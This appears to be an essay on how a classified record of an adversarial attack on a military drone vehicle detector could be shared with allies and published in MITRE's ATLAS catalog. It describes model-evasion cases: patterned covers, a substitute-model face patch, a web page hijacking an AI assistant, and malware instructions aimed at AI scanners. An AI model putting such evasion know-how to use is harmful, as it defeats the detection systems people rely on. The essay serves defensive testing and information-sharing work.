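The platform could still produce something close to a record. It accepts validation code, so a tester could submit her detector and ask for its detection rates on covered and uncovered vehicles, without any pictures leaving Ukraine. This would work only if Ukrainian staff had labelled the covers and were willing to release the rates, and it is unclear whether either is true. Ukraine's defence ministry says its own system detects 70% of all targets in real time. A tester would be most interested in the other 30%, especially if someone had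 recorded how the enemy hid them.

Ukraine also has a reason to keep such results out of public catalogs. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage, and Ukraine would lose some of that leverage if anyone could download the data. Kyiv may therefore share more with its partners than Washington does, but no more with the public.

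### Releasing the covers record to Britain

Suppose a British liaison officer hears about the covers in May and asks for the record so that British engineers can test their own detector. The Americans have marked the record Secret and NOFORN. A Ukrainian drone made some of the later flights that confirmed the vehicles' locations.

The disclosure officer first has to sort the contents. Information about the detector counts as military materiel, while information about the enemy's covers counts as military intelligence, for which a second set of rules also applies. He checks that Britain may receive both kinds at Secret, and then goes through the record:

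| Part of the record | Who must consent | What Britain receives |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the covers | The US service that flew the drone | The photograph, without location data |
| Suspected cause | The same service | The suspicion, labelled as one |
| Vehicle detector version 4.2 | The service, and the manufacturer for any design details it owns | The version number only |
| Detection rates of 90% and 55% | The service, and Ukraine if its flights contributed to the counts | The rates and counts, at Secret |
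| Later flights | The service and Ukraine | "Confirmed by other means" |
| Dates and sector | The service | "April" |

The sector is removed because British engineers do not need it to test a detector, so it fails the fifth test. The Ukrainian flights are a bigger obstacle because Ukraine again has a say over its own information, and the directive requires its written consent. If a Ukrainian flight revealed 15 of the 120 covered vehicles, Ukraine could object to releasing the 55% figure as well as the description of the flight. The analyst could recalculate the rate without those vehicles, but the detector had probably missed most of them, so the new rate would make it look better than the old one did.

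The officer also has to keep the warnings in the record. If he deletes the explanation of how the analyst found the vehicles, because it reveals sources, he should still say that the count omits vehicles nobody found and that the notes on light are missing.

The new version would be Secret and releasable to Britain. British officials could not pass it to Canada, and a Canadian request in June would require another American decision. The liaison officer can save work by listing in his first request the other countries and the cleared British companies likely to need it.

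### Objections to sharing

Leaks are the main objection, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each government had an independent 2% chance of leaking a record in a year, the chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98ⁿ for n governments) would be about 8% for four allies and 47% for 31. The 2% is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the calculation shows why officials prefer small groups. Byman adds that Russia and China are much better than jihadist groups were at penetrating allied services. American leaks have exposed allies' secrets too, so allied governments have the same worry about sharing with Washington.

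The damage from a leak depends on what the recipients received. A photograph of the covers could go to all of NATO with little risk, while the more sensitive detection rates went to a smaller group. Intelligence staff already use a tearline to separate a less sensitive version of a report from the rest. The analyst could write that version on the day he made the record.

Sharing can also expose weaknesses in a partner's system. If British engineers find that the covers blind their detector, that result is more sensitive for Britain than the American record was. The two governments could agree in advance that Britain will report only whether the covers affected its model, or report nothing until it has a fix. Even a yes or no would help the Americans judge whether the weakness carries over between models.

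Commercial secrets are the remaining difficulty. A manufacturer may fear that a foreign competitor will learn how its detector works. That is a fair reason to remove design details, and the directive generally requires the owner's consent to release them. The manufacturer may also fear that a foreign customer will learn how often the detector fails, but that is a poor reason to leave the customer's crews without a warning. A failure rate that the government measured itself is probably not the company's property, but a dispute about that could take months. The directive tells program staff to plan for foreign disclosure from the start of a purchase, so they could settle the question then with a contract clause that lets the government report failures to every ally that flies the product.

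## Writing a publishable version and submitting it to a catalog

The record of the patterned covers can go to London still marked Secret. But anyone can read a public catalog, including the enemy who made the covers, so someone must first write a version with nothing classified or controlled in it and get permission to release it.

### Ways to make the content publishable

Declassification removes the marking from the information itself. Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classified the information, or a successor or supervisor with the right authority, can declassify it and must do so once it no longer meets the tests for secrecy. In exceptional cases they may also release information that still meets the tests, if the public interest outweighs the damage. Declassification gives a tester the most information, because the counts and the warnings about them can be published together.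 But it is slow, because officials would have little reason to declassify the detection rates until version 4.2 left service, and by then fewer people would need them.

Using a tear line is quicker. The author puts a less sensitive version of the report below the line while still remembering which details matter, and nobody has to change an existing marking. However, the text below the line may still be classified, at a lower level. Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued in 2012, sets the rules for tear lines at US intelligence agencies. It covers intelligence reports, so a drone unit writing up a faulty detector might have no duty to add a tear line.

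Re-sourcing means finding the same claim in open material and citing that instead, which lets readers check the evidence themselves. For example, anyone could write up the tyres on Russian bombers from satellite pictures and Schuyler Moore's public remark without opening a secret file. Re-sourcing is safest when the author has never seen the classified record. Under the order, a leak does not declassify anything, and an analyst who has read the record and picks one news story out of twenty may be telling the enemy which one is right.

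Whichever method the author chooses, the text needs review before publication. Under Instruction 5230.29, Defense Department staff send it to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which can clear it, clear it with changes or refuse. Reviewers look for classified information, controlled technical data and conflicts with policy. MITRE also puts its catalog, ATLAS, through a release process, and its list of ATLAS updates carries a release number and the words "Approved for public release".

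For the truck covers, it is probably best to write a tear line on the same day as the record and then send it for review. If a photograph of a covered truck later appears in the press, someone else can use it to write the catalog entry.

### Cyber Command's malware samples

The US military has published evidence of hostile activity before. In November 2018, US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, which tracks and disrupts foreign hackers, began uploading unclassified malware samples to VirusTotal, a Google-owned site that checks files against dozens of antivirus products. Researchers linked the first two files to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. By 2023 the command said it had released more than 90 samples. In July 2022 it also published 20 technical indicators of malware that Ukraine's security service had found on Ukrainian networks.

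The command said it wanted to improve security worldwide. General Paul Nakasone, who then led it, also argued that exposure frustrates hostile governments, which have to replace a tool once antivirus companies can recognise it. Ninety samples in about four years is very few by VirusTotal's standards, but the program shows that a military command can release such evidence routinely.

A malware file is much easier to release than details of a model failure. The file is the enemy's own tool, whereas a detection rate reveals a weakness in an American system. Anyone can run the file to confirm that it is malicious, but confirming the fall from 90% to 55% requires the detector and the video. Antivirus companies can also block a known file within hours, while retraining a detector may take months, and the enemy can use the published rate in the meantime.

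The cover itself is the equivalent of the malware file. If soldiers capture one, the army could publish a flat photograph of it, with a scale and a colour chart, and say nothing about any detector. The enemy would learn that the cover had been captured, just as hackers learn from VirusTotal that someone has found their tool. Other armies might copy the pattern, but criminals can also reuse published malware, and Cyber Command evidently accepts that risk.

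### What ATLAS asks for

Each case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 edition of the catalog's data file, has a name, summary, target, actor, date and type ("Incident" or "Exercise"). Incident entries also list who reported them. Each case study then describes the attack in steps, with a numbered technique, a tactic and a sentence or two on what the attacker did for each step. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the ATLAS website automatically checks uploaded case studies against a set format.

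The format allows more discretion than a security officer might expect. One entry lists its target only as "Commercial ML Phishing Webpage Detector", and several list the actor as "Unknown". An author can give a date to the day, the month or the year. An army could therefore hide the unit, the drone and the week of the attack without leaving a field blank.

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, whose *Case Studies Page* set three conditions for inclusion. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, the target had to be a production, commercial system, and the contributor needed permission to share the information or had to have published it already. A strict reading of the second condition would exclude most military detectors. MITRE has evidently relaxed it, because one later case study describes an attack on a customer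 service agent that the researchers built themselves. The permission condition is the one that matters for the analyst, who can meet it only through review.

Case studies usually cite public sources, but apparently don't have to. Four of the 11 case studies on the old page list "None" as their source. One of the four is the attack on facial recognition that later became ATLAS's well-known tax fraud case. In the July 2026 file, 51 of the 52 newest case studies cite at least one public source. The exception is a test in which the red team at iProov, a company that sells face verification, used swapped faces to defeat checks on mobile phones. If MITRE can accept a company's account of an attack without a public source, it could presumably accept an army's, although an editor would have more trouble questioning the army about it.

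MITRE is stricter about ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Contribute* page rules out techniques that only laboratories or red teams have used, and asks for at least one public reference for each new example of a hacking group's methods. ATLAS readily accepts exercises, which make up 39 of the same 52 case studies. The other 13 are incidents.

MITRE also updates ATLAS quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS moved to monthly releases and gained new submission tools in its latest phase of work. When the security company HiddenLayer showed in February 2026 that a web page could take over the AI assistant OpenClaw, MITRE created a case study dated three days after the demonstration. If a military case takes two years to appear, most of the delay will have come before MITRE received it.

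Contributors from industry also have a commercial motive that the analyst lacks. Trend Micro, a security company, advertised its own accepted case study as "a major milestone" and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. An analyst who gets the covers into ATLAS wins no customers and can't tell most people that he did it.

### The AI Incident Sharing scheme

Contributors who do not want a public entry can use AI Incident Sharing, a scheme that MITRE developed with more than 15 companies and announced in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a group of trusted contributors. It also considers each submitter's organisation for membership of that group.

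The analyst can't prove that the enemy meant to fool the detector, but he doesn't have to, because the scheme covers accidents as well as attacks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the useful information as the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The reports are based on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat data between computers. MITRE's Christina Liaghati told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024) that her team had deliberately kept the number of required fields small.

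MITRE has said little in public about how it anonymises reports, and its announcements do not mention classified material. Whatever MITRE's rules are, the analyst would break the law by entering Secret figures on a public website, and a promise to protect the submission wouldn't change its classification. The analyst also may not submit controlled unclassified information unless an official has authorised MITRE to receive it.

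Liaghati told IT Brew that anonymity lets organisations share incidents without fear for their reputations. That helps a bank that has lost money to a fake face and mainly wants to keep its name out of the news. The army is not supposed to keep incidents secret to protect its reputation, and the covers record is secret because of its technical content. Even if MITRE removed every name, the record would still contain the sentence that would help an enemy.

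A military test office could still use the scheme to receive reports. It could submit an unclassified failure from its own range, with approval, and ask to join the trusted group. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) announced a plan to speed up the sharing of anonymised incidents, but it is unclear how many MITRE has received or whether any came from an armed force.

### Military entries in July 2026

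The July 2026 edition of ATLAS has 68 case studies, numbered CS0000 to CS0067, and none describes an attack on a military AI system. This finding is based on the stated target and summary of each of the 52 newest entries, and on the titles, attack steps and descriptions in earlier versions of the catalog for the 16 oldest. A system counts as military here if an armed force or defence ministry operated it, so an attack on a commercial product that soldiers also use would not count. MITRE may have added a military case since July.

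One entry does name a defence target. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LAMEHUG that targeted the country's security and defence sector, and attributed it to APT28. The malware used a language model to generate its commands, so AI was the attacker's tool, and the victims' computers didn't need to run any. The case is still encouraging, because a government at war published its evidence and MITRE created an entry that December. However, CERT-UA, like Cyber Command, was publishing a malicious file.

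CS0032 is the closest match to the covers among the incidents. Analysts found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial system that detects fake websites. The attackers had apparently edited the logos by hand, and the changes got past the model that compares images, but other parts of the system caught the sites. The enemy's covers may be just as crude, and the analyst found their effect similarly, by reviewing recordings.

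ATLAS also includes attacks that failed. In one, malware contained instructions meant to fool AI virus checkers, but they had no effect on the models researchers tried. In another, a syntax error stopped malicious code planted in an Amazon coding tool. The enemy therefore could not conclude from an "Incident" label alone that his covers had worked. But the summaries of both cases give the outcome, so an entry that left it out would look odd and invite guesses.

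### Three versions of the covers record

Suppose the program office has added to the analyst's notes that the manufacturer built the detector by retraining a particular public model on drone footage. The first version below is the full record, the second is for testers who may see controlled unclassified information, and the third is for ATLAS.

| Field | Full record (Secret) | Restricted version (controlled unclassified) | Public version |
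|---|---|---|---|
| System | Reconnaissance drone, colour camera, vehicle detector 4.2 | Colour camera on a drone, vehicle detector 4.2 | Vehicle detector for aerial video |
| Model type | The public model's name and how the maker retrained it | The public model's name | Left out |
| Time and place | 2 to 15 April, one sector | April | The year |
| Covers | Photographs with place and time | Photograph without location data | Photograph without location data |
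| Result | 90% of uncovered vehicles found, 55% of covered ones | Left out | Left out |
| Suspected cause | The covers confuse the detector | Left out | Left out |
| Warnings | Light not recorded; some covered vehicles may be missing from the count | The covers may be ordinary camouflage | The covers may be ordinary camouflage |

A public summary might read:

A military force placed patterned covers on vehicles in an area where drones with automated vehicle detection were flying. The covers may have been ordinary camouflage. This entry gives no results.

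The author could link the summary to the technique "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015). The entry would have few other steps, because nobody knows whether the enemy designed the pattern using a copy of the detector or just chose it for its appearance.

An ATLAS editor would have good reason to reject this summary. It describes trucks under patterned cloth, and without the detection rates, nothing in it shows that a model was significantly involved. Removing details to get a summary cleared therefore makes the catalog less likely to accept it.

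One solution is to publish an experiment in place of the incident. A laboratory could print the pattern, hang it on a truck and fly a camera over it, using a detector that anyone can download. It could publish the model's name, the pictures and the detection rates, and ATLAS could list the result as an exercise. None of the figures would come from version 4.2. The enemy could have run the same experiment, although publication would spare them the work. Reviewers would also have to consider how closely the public model resembles the military one, and whether a military laboratory's sudden interest in this pattern would reveal the incident. University researchers who had seen the covers in a news photograph would avoid that last problem.

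### What each omission costs a tester

Without the model type, the tester can't reproduce the attack. Suppose she prints the pattern from the public photograph, and her own detector still finds the truck on 28 of 30 passes. Her detector may be resistant to the pattern, or her printer may have got the colours wrong. If she knew which public model the manufacturer had started from, she could run that model on the same video. If it missed the truck, she would know that her copy of the cover worked and that her own detector had resisted the pattern. The restricted version lets her do this, though version 4.2 may differ from the public model after all its retraining.

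The public version leaves out the 35-point drop, so she can't tell how important the covers are. She may have ten deceptions on her list and range time to test only four. A cover that hides a third of the vehicles from the detector should go near the top, while one that lowers detection by only two points can wait.

The size of the drop also determines how many flights she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent passes in each condition is

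n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35² ≈ 22

For a fall from 90% to 80%, the same formula gives 196 passes for each condition. A tester who doesn't know what size of effect to expect must either fly about 200 passes with the cover and 200 without, or fly 22 of each and accept about a 15% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Knowing the classified figure for the fall could save her several days on the range.

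The warnings are the easiest part to keep, but an author in a hurry is quite likely to cut them. The essential warning in the full record is that notes on light are missing, since dusk could account for around half of the drop. If the covers' true effect in daylight were a fall from 96% to 75%, even a cleared tester who saw only "90% to 55%" would plan too few flights. By the same formula, she would plan 22 passes in each condition when she needed about 40.

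### A restricted supplement to the public catalog

A test planner who can read classified reports can copy ATLAS onto a Secret network and attach her own notes to its technique numbers without waiting for any of this to become public. The catalog's files come with scripts for customising and expanding it, according to Ecosyste.ms, and MITRE offers a web tool, ATLAS Navigator, for annotating its table of techniques. If she leaves the public files untouched and keeps her notes in a separate file, she can replace the public part every month without losing her own work.

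An entry for the covers might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public technique | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model |
| ATLAS edition last checked | July 2026 |
| What happened | Patterned covers; colour camera; vehicle detector 4.2 |
| Result | 90% to 55%; light not recorded; cause not established |
| Suggested trial | Bare, plain tarpaulin and patterned cover, in daylight and at dusk |
| Source and marking | Report number; a marking for each line |
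| Last retest | None |
| Next review | When the detector changes, or in three months |

The public number gives everyone a common reference. A planner on another program, or an allied planner with her own supplement, can look up AML.T0015 and find the note without knowing what the unit called the covers. An uncleared contractor can use the public entry under the same number. If an attack has no public number, as may be true of some kinds of sensor spoofing, the planner can assign a local number and check each new edition for a public one.

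Data should move only from the public network to the Secret one. Even a list of the technique numbers that have secret notes would show an enemy which attack methods American forces had encountered, so it needs the same protection as the notes.

### Planning without access

A planner without clearance can still do better than copying the examples in ATLAS. To find threats missing from the catalog, Foundjem and colleagues used a language model to extract attack methods from more than 300 scientific articles, and also searched 854 software repositories. A planner could run a similar search on a narrower subject, such as physical attacks on aerial detectors, and check the results by hand. The search would find attacks that researchers have thought of, which may differ from those the enemy is using.

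ATLAS has at least one useful example for her trials. MITRE's own red team made a physical patch that caused a commercial face identification service to mistake one person for another. The team built a substitute model from open data, designed the patch on it, then used the patch against the real service. She could follow the same steps with a vehicle detector and a printed sheet.

She can also ask someone with access to classified reports to review her plan. Without mentioning any report, he can return the plan with extra trials, including one with a patterned cover. To avoid pointing to the real case, he might add five trials, only one of them from a classified report. That wastes some range time, and a security officer would still have to agree that the revised plan was unclassified. But she would run the right test, which the public entry could not have led her to, without learning why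 it was added.

### When the supplement goes stale

A supplement can become outdated when the public catalog changes. Technique names are a poor way to index entries because MITRE sometimes changes them, for example from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Tactics are not much more stable. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic in two. ATLAS borrows much of its structure from ATT&CK, and in 2024 Colter and colleagues described a policy of updating the two together, but the July 2026 edition of ATLAS still had the undivided tactic. A supplement organised by technique number should need much less work when ATLAS makes the same split than one organised by tactic, which may need re-sorting.

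Each ATLAS technique also has a last-modified date, which a short script could compare with the date of the planner's note. Comparing dates alone will produce false alarms. The first techniques in the July 2026 file are all dated May 27, 2026, which looks like a single edit across the file, so it is safer to compare the wording as well. For ATT&CK, MITRE publishes machine-readable lists of changes, so a script can pick out the entries that affect her notes.

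Changes in the field matter more. The note on the covers applies to version 4.2. When version 4.3 arrives, the planner should keep the note but mark it "untested", because retraining may not have removed the weakness. If she can borrow a captured cover, 22 passes with it and 22 without will usually show whether a drop of the original size is still there. A trial this short could easily miss a smaller drop, so a clean result would justify moving the note down the list but not deleting it. She should also ask the intelligence staff whether the enemy still uses the covers. If the pattern has changed, the old figures are weak evidence about the new one.

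A note can also stay classified after the need for secrecy has passed. If a newspaper prints a photograph of the covers, or a university publishes tests of the same pattern, the planner should ask the classifying official to review the marking. Otherwise, uncleared testers may not get the warning in her supplement until long after the enemy and anyone who reads the news know about the covers.
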